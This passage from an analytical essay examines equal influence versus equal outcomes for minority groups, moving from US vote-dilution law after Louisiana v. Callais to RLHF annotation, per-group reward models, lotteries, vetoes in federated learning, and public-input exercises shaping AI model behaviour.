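Gilens replied that democracy by coincidence isn't enough, partly because the groups do disagree on some important economic questions. A more recent comparison of many countries by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell found that the rich have only a slight edge in getting the policies they support.

Someone who accepts Kolodny's argument should be troubled by even perfect coincidental representation, because people with middle incomes would still be living under decisions that others had more opportunity to influence. On Dworkin's dependent view, they would have little to complain about while the coincidence lasted. They would still have some reason for concern, because nothing would protect them if the preferences of the affluent changed.

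### Equal votes in unequal districts

In vote dilution cases, American courts have had to decide how much an equal vote is worth to a group that can't elect anyone with it. Electoral rules dilute a group's votes when they reduce the value of those votes without taking any of them away.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) gives the example of a state with one circular district that is 90% Black, surrounded by five districts that are 90% White. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and White residents for Republicans. The legislature then cuts the circle into six slices and gives one to each of six new districts.

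If the districts all have the same population, Black residents are about 23% of the state. Under the old map, they could elect one of the six representatives. If the new map spreads them evenly, they are 23% of every district and can't elect any. Each resident still has one vote in a district of equal size, so both maps satisfy the simple view.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1982, prohibits electoral practices that result in members of a racial group having "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect the representatives they want. It expressly gives no group a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. Courts therefore have to decide what a group is entitled to beyond an equal vote but short of proportional representation.

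The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes a test with three preconditions that courts used from 1986. The minority had to be large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, it had to be politically cohesive, and the White majority had to vote as a bloc that usually defeated the minority's candidates. The last two conditions are close to a definition of a persistent minority. A group that met all three then had to show that, given all the circumstances, the political process wasn't equally open to it.

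On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed this protection considerably. It held, six to three, that Section 2 had not required Louisiana to create a second majority-Black district, and that the state's use of race to draw one was unconstitutional. A map now violates Section 2 only if the evidence supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

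Justice Samuel Alito reasons in the majority opinion that "opportunity" means a chance of winning, not a win. A voter's chance depends on who else lives in the district, which depends on the criteria the state uses to draw its map. Minority voters are therefore entitled to whatever chance results from the state's permissible criteria, "nothing less and nothing more". Those criteria can include helping a political party.

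Challengers now have to produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's legitimate goals, including its partisan ones. They also have to show that differences in party support don't explain the racial voting pattern. In Kagan's example, a legislature could say it wanted six Republican seats. A map that restored the circle would fail the new test because it would result in a Democrat being elected. Kagan concludes that the law no longer covers even this classic case.

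Some of the majority's arguments are compatible with the view that dilution is harmful. It holds that the Fifteenth Amendment, on which the Act rests, prohibits only intentional discrimination, so Congress can't use it to ban unequal effects alone. It objects that drawing districts by race assumes that people of the same race think alike. It also fears that where race and party are closely linked, a party could present an ordinary political defeat as racial discrimination.

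The dissent replies that Congress amended Section 2 in 1982 to remove the need to prove intent. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* likewise argues that the decision reduces the section to a restatement of the constitutional ban on deliberate dilution. The majority denies that courts must find intent, but requiring a strong inference of intent is close to the same thing. The link between race and party used to help show that a minority was cohesive and would always lose, but now it gives the state a defence.

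Within a month of the decision, Louisiana's legislature had approved a map that eliminated a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). Six Southern states redrew their maps in all. In the November midterms, Republicans failed to make the gains they expected in four of the six, according to an analysis by the election law scholar Travis Crum (Schoenherr, *WashU Expert*, 2026). Crum credits very high Black turnout, but says nobody can know whether it will last and expects the decision to matter more when states redraw their maps after 2030. The main alternatives to Section 2 are state voting rights acts and the way Democratic-led states draw their own districts (Wang, *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights*, 2026).

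High turnout can overcome dilution when margins are small, but it couldn't in Kagan's example. If every Black resident voted and only half of White residents did, White voters would still outnumber Black voters by about 38 to 23 in each district.

### Do annotators have a claim to a say?

Arguments about political power don't automatically apply to people who compare a chatbot's outputs for pay. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that annotators have authority of their own only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees, at least implicitly, to be bound by their choices. The paper compares such a group to a small legislature. Being hired by a company doesn't by itself give a lone annotator any authority.

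If annotators are instead there to provide evidence of what the public wants, the developer's duty is to estimate those preferences accurately. An annotator whose group is already well represented in the data then has no complaint if the developer ignores their answers, just as someone has no complaint if a pollster doesn't call them. The people the model will affect have the claim to a result, and most of them never annotate anything.

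The difference affects how a developer should handle disagreement. Checking whether annotators agree with one another makes sense if the question has a correct answer, but not if they are representing a divided public, because their disagreement is then part of what they are there to report. The paper recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators' role for each. This is similar to Dworkin's distinction, since how formal an output should be depends largely on what people prefer, while whether it is true does not.

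If annotators do have authority, the paper treats majority rule as a natural starting point, particularly where people vote on many issues and those who lose on one may win on others. It adds that a minority with very different preferences may justify weighting annotators by group. The defence of majority rule is weakest for that minority, because if the same annotators are outvoted on tone, length and subject matter, adding more questions doesn't give them more chances to win.

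## Can one system give groups both?

A system can give groups both equal influence and equal error if it can treat each group differently, for example by training a separate model for each. When everyone must share the same output, every remedy has a drawback. Random choice gives people equal chances but not equal results, vetoes favour whoever likes the starting model, and a vote on which standard to use needs a rule for counting the votes.

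### A model for each group

In the answer-length example, where 80% of people want a setting of 0 and 20% want 1, giving each group its own setting ends the conflict. Both groups then have zero error, and each has complete influence over its own setting and none over the other's. If the groups had different noise floors, separate settings would equalise their excess error but not their raw error.

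Gopinadh and colleagues' method, PA-RLHF, does the same for reward models. The researchers simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons between answers to 20 prompts. PA-RLHF sorts the raters into three clusters and fits a separate reward model to each cluster's choices.

| Group (the paper's labels) | Accuracy, one reward model | Accuracy, separate reward models |
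|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Error fell for every group, but the group that began with the lowest error ended with the highest. The three groups were the same size to begin with, so these results are about error rather than influence.

The test was also small. It used a quarter of the raters, or about 80 comparisons per group, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. The two largest gains are too big to be due to chance, but the narrowing of the gap could be. The single reward model was right only 46.9% of the time overall, no better than guessing, so some of the improvement may be due to a weak baseline.

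Separate models also require a developer to know which group a user belongs to. PA-RLHF infers this from the outputs a person prefers, so a new user would first have to choose between some outputs. Its clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone in the wrong cluster helps shape a model for other people and has no influence over the one that would suit them.

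### When everyone shares one output

Knowing what each group wants doesn't settle what to do when a committee needs one statement or a couple needs one restaurant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people to endorse. A language model writes several candidates, another model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The paper cites a 2024 finding that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

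In a system like this, unequal error causes unequal influence. Suppose the model predicts which of two statements each person prefers and votes for it on their behalf, and its predictions are right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another. On average, a member of the first group adds a net 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 votes to the side they support, while a member of the second adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Everyone has one vote, but members of the first group have four times the influence. A developer who knew the accuracies could count the second group's predicted votes four times, though that would also magnify the random errors in them.

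If the predictions were equally accurate for everyone, each person would have an equal vote, and the majority would win. Blending average and worst-group training, or using the angular mean that Baharav and colleagues studied, would change how much the minority gets. Neither would give the groups equal error while counting each person equally.

### Letting a random person decide

Another way to share a single system is random dictatorship, which means drawing a person at random for each question and doing what that person prefers. Everyone has the same chance of deciding, so influence is equal between people. Kim and colleagues prove that each group's favourite output then appears exactly in proportion to the group's size. People also can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but a developer can't apply the rule using pooled comparisons alone.

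Drawing a person at random to decide makes the results proportional to group size rather than equal, so a 20% minority still loses 80% of disputes. Drawing a group at random would equalise the results, but each member of the minority would then be four times as likely to decide as a member of the majority.

The lottery has another cost when a compromise is possible. These are the expected errors in the answer-length example:

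| Rule | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting of 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Random person decides | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Fixed setting of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random group decides | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each lottery produces the same average setting as the fixed rule above it but is worse for both groups, because squared error is higher when the setting swings between 0 and 1 than when it stays at the average. The lottery makes more sense when a chatbot can only do one thing or the other, because a majority vote then gives the minority none of what it wants.

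Random choice does badly when nearly everyone likes an option that is hardly anyone's favourite. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives an upper limit on this loss when voters choose with some randomness. With $m$ options, the best option gives people at most $me^{\beta}$ times as much total satisfaction as random choice does on average, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick what they like. For ten options and a $\beta$ of 1, the limit is about 27. The paper also constructs cases where the loss grows in proportion to the number of options.

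Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can give every person the same average satisfaction as a lottery would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by using a single model instead of running the lottery. The proof assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of an output's features and that the model chooses between two options with some probability. Satisfaction matches only on average over all questions, so the minority may win on different questions than it would in a lottery.

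They also tested the idea on real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot outputs. Random choice, ordinary RLHF and maximising total satisfaction each left some of these people worse off than a coin toss between the two options would have. But when people's choices were highly consistent, satisfaction varied least from person to person under random choice.

Many people reject the idea anyway, and Feffer and colleagues summarise their objections. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found such rules unattractive partly because they ignore everybody except the person drawn. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his co-authors point out that people may trust their colleagues' preferences more than a stranger's, so they might think the procedure unfair even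 though it gives a minority its proportional share.

These objections are strongest for a single important decision. If a chatbot picked a new person at random to decide each of 100 disputed questions about tone or length, a 20% minority would usually decide between 12 and 28 of them, and the system wouldn't ignore anyone's preferences for long.

### Vetoes

A veto protects a group without letting it decide for everyone else. In federated learning, the server could accept only combined updates that don't make the shared model worse for any client. Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, developed a method along these lines. If client $i$ proposes the update $g_i$, the combined update $g$ has to satisfy

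$$g \cdot g_i > 0$$

for every client taking part. A positive product means that a small enough step in the direction of $g$ should lower that client's loss.

Plain averaging often breaks this condition. Suppose two clients have 80% and 20% of the data and propose updates of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. The weighted average has a dot product of −0.2 with the smaller client's update, so it would raise that client's loss. In the first round of training, CRAFT would instead turn the combined update further toward the smaller client's, until its dot products with the larger and smaller clients' updates were 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. These targets match the clients' shares of the data, so the clients would benefit unequally even though they have an equal right to block an update.

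The combined update gets longer as the angle between the two clients' own updates widens. At 170 degrees, it is more than five times as long as at 120 degrees, and it points 82 degrees away from one client's update and 88 degrees away from the other's. At 180 degrees, no update can satisfy both clients.

The answer-length example has only one parameter, so the two groups are exactly opposed whenever the setting is between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0.7, the majority vetoes any increase and the minority vetoes any decrease, so it stays there, with errors of 0.49 for the majority and 0.09 for the minority. If it starts at 0.1, it also stays there, with errors of 0.01 and 0.81. The groups agree on a change only when the setting starts outside this range. From 1.5, for example, small steps would bring it down to 1, where the minority would block any further decrease.

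Each group has the same veto whatever its size, so the rule formally treats the groups equally. But the result depends almost entirely on the starting model, which neither group chose, so the rule favours the status quo, as a unanimity vote does.

Large models have so many parameters that some change will often help everyone, at least when the clients agree on the right answers. In tests on images of handwritten characters and on photographs, CRAFT did much better than plain averaging or agnostic federated learning, the early form of worst-group training:

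| Method | Characters: average accuracy | Characters: worst-served tenth | Photographs: average accuracy | Photographs: worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.0% | 30.5% | 35.6% | 1.5% |
| Agnostic federated learning | 54.8% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| CRAFT | 70.6% | 47.4% | 80.6% | 47.9% |

Error was still far from equal, since the best-served tenth of clients did 40 points better than the worst-served tenth on characters and 52 points better on photographs. Clients could also use the veto only in rounds they took part in, and each round included only 10 of the 1,000 clients in the character test and 100 of 1,000 in the photograph test. Earlier participants keep some influence, though, because CRAFT picks the update closest to the previous round's from among those that meet its targets.

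A developer can remove the dependence on the starting model by choosing a different baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider maximising total satisfaction, provided nobody ends up worse off than if the chatbot chose at random. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below that baseline.

Requiring that no group do worse than under random choice can give a tiny group a great deal of power. If a chatbot must answer either briefly or at length, and two groups want opposite things, any split other than 50/50 leaves one group below that level. The chatbot would therefore have to split its answers evenly even if the minority were 1% of people. When researchers used real preferences, average satisfaction fell as they raised the required minimum, and a small number of people accounted for the decline.

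### Letting people choose the standard

People who disagree about outputs might still agree on how to decide between them. A developer could give everyone an equal vote on whether to aim for equal influence, equal error or something else, and then apply the winning option even if its results are unequal.

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment with this structure by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. They asked 34 groups of five students to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The options were to maximise the lowest income, the average income, or the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a cap on inequality. The chosen principle determined what the participants were paid. In the examples participants studied beforehand, they knew only the probability of being in each of five income classes.

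People can agree on a rule more easily when they don't know which group they belong to. In the answer-length example, suppose people knew only that they had an 80% chance of being in the majority, and cared only about their expected error. They would all choose to count each person equally, because that rule has the lower average error. But chatbot users know what they want, and members of the minority do better when each group counts equally. If people vote in their own interest, the majority chooses the rule that suits it, as it would if people voted on the settings directly.

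Language models rarely offer people a choice of rule unless someone tells them to. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models the ratings of two users for five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. C has the highest total, but D has the highest minimum. Across 1,200 conflicts of this kind, these are the shares in which each model recommended a single option:

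| Who decides how to combine preferences | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody says | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The user keeps the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The user lets the model choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. They usually did recommend an option when both users liked it best, so they weren't reluctant to answer in general.

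The models also differed in which rule they applied. When nobody said who should decide, GPT recommended the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time on made-up ratings, compared with 43.9% for Claude and 59.2% for Qwen. With real film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 55.6%. Repeating the same question changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, so the inconsistency came from leaving the rule open.

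A single instruction is therefore enough to give the choice back to people, but Du's prompts gave it back to "the user", who was only one of the two parties. In the example with C and D, the person who rated C at 9 would favour the highest total, and the other person would favour the highest minimum. Asking only one of them which rule to use is much the same as letting that person pick the option.

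### Which compromises people judge fair

If people broadly agreed on a rule for fair compromise, developers could adopt it with little controversy. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose between proposals for improving local healthcare. Suppose one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of two others, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first gives the larger sum of savings ($203 against $153), but the second gives the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

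When the product and sum rules disagreed, 54% of answers favoured the product and 17% favoured the sum. Participants could also choose a third option. Support for the product rose to between 67% and 76% when charts helped people compare the proposals. Participants also preferred the product to maximising the smallest benefit. Without charts, only 42% chose the best proposal even when the sum and the product agreed on it, so many people probably found the numbers hard to follow.

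The product rule is the same idea as proportional fairness, the standard based on percentage gains, and both depend on the zero point. If we add $100 to every figure in the example, the differences between the proposals stay the same, but the unequal one now has the higher product. People's intuitions may not change to match.

The experiment also does not test the main question about minorities, because the groups were all the same size. Someone who prefers $51 for everyone when each group has 33 people may feel differently when one group has 5 people and another has 90. Moore and colleagues also mention earlier experiments, including Frohlich's, in which people preferred maximising the total to helping the worst off. It is too early to conclude that there is one rule everyone accepts.

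The choice of rule matters only when the rules lead to different decisions. The sum and the product did so in about 17% of randomly generated cases, but in only 0.7% of cases from a dataset of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. A system that makes millions of decisions would still have many cases where the rules differ, and those cases could all affect the same group.

### Who chooses how to choose?

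Voting on the standard can lead to a regress, because people first need a rule for allocating votes, and they can disagree about that too. In the answer-length example, if each person has one vote on how to weight the groups, the 80% majority chooses to weight each person equally. If each group has one vote, the result is a tie.

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) treats choosing a rule as a technical problem. One usual approach is to list the conditions a good rule should meet and look for a rule that meets them. Another is to assume a statistical model of how people's votes arise and derive the best rule from it. Both require first choosing the conditions or the model, so the paper examines what makes a good "rule picking rule". Its answer can make the choice more systematic, but someone still has to decide to use it.

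Counting persons would be selected here if people used it to choose the rule, but that is a weak reason to stop the regress there, because a dictator would also choose dictatorship. Unanimous agreement is a more convincing reason, although it gives each person a veto and so depends on what happens if they don't agree. In practice, the regress usually ends at a procedure that people already accept, such as one person, one vote. Their acceptance is a reason to respect the procedure, but it won't satisfy a persistent minority whose complaint is about that procedure.

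### Asking the public

AI companies have asked the public how models should behave, but mostly without testing whether the results suit every group equally. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of American adults helped write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants could propose principles and vote on each other's, so they had equal formal opportunities to contribute. The researchers then combined the proposals into one document. According to Anthropic, it shared about half its values with the constitution the company had written for its chatbot, Claude.

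The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on BBQ, a standard test, and did as well as the other model on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a model can avoid stereotypes about a group and still give its members answers they don't like.

Anthropic's more recent exercises are larger, but participants did not vote on how Claude should behave. One survey asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and found that 64% feared job losses from AI. For its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company drew on what 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries said they wanted from AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic describing the longer constitution it published in January 2026 as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior".

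Citizens' assemblies involve fewer people but let them discuss issues in more depth. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that brought together 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals about AI. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. Discussion may help people find compromises that a vote would miss, but an assembly's proposals affect a model only if a developer or a government acts on them.

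For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. That average could hide a large difference between groups, since it would also be 80% if agreement were 85% for four fifths of people and 60% for the rest.

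Participation wasn't equal either. About a third of participants lived in the United States, everyone had to be able to read English, and some people reviewed four times as many prompts as others. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. It left their disagreements, where the two standards conflict, for future research. Its staff then decided which changes to adopt, without checking the final proposals with participants.

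OpenAI's staff still have the final say. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, and people from several departments approve them. The Spec separates defaults, which users can override, from hard rules, which they can't. Defaults reduce the conflict between groups because someone who wants longer answers can ask for them, though people whom the default suits never have to ask. An equal say would matter more for hard rules, since users can't override them. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt the public's proposals when they would change rules with higher authority.
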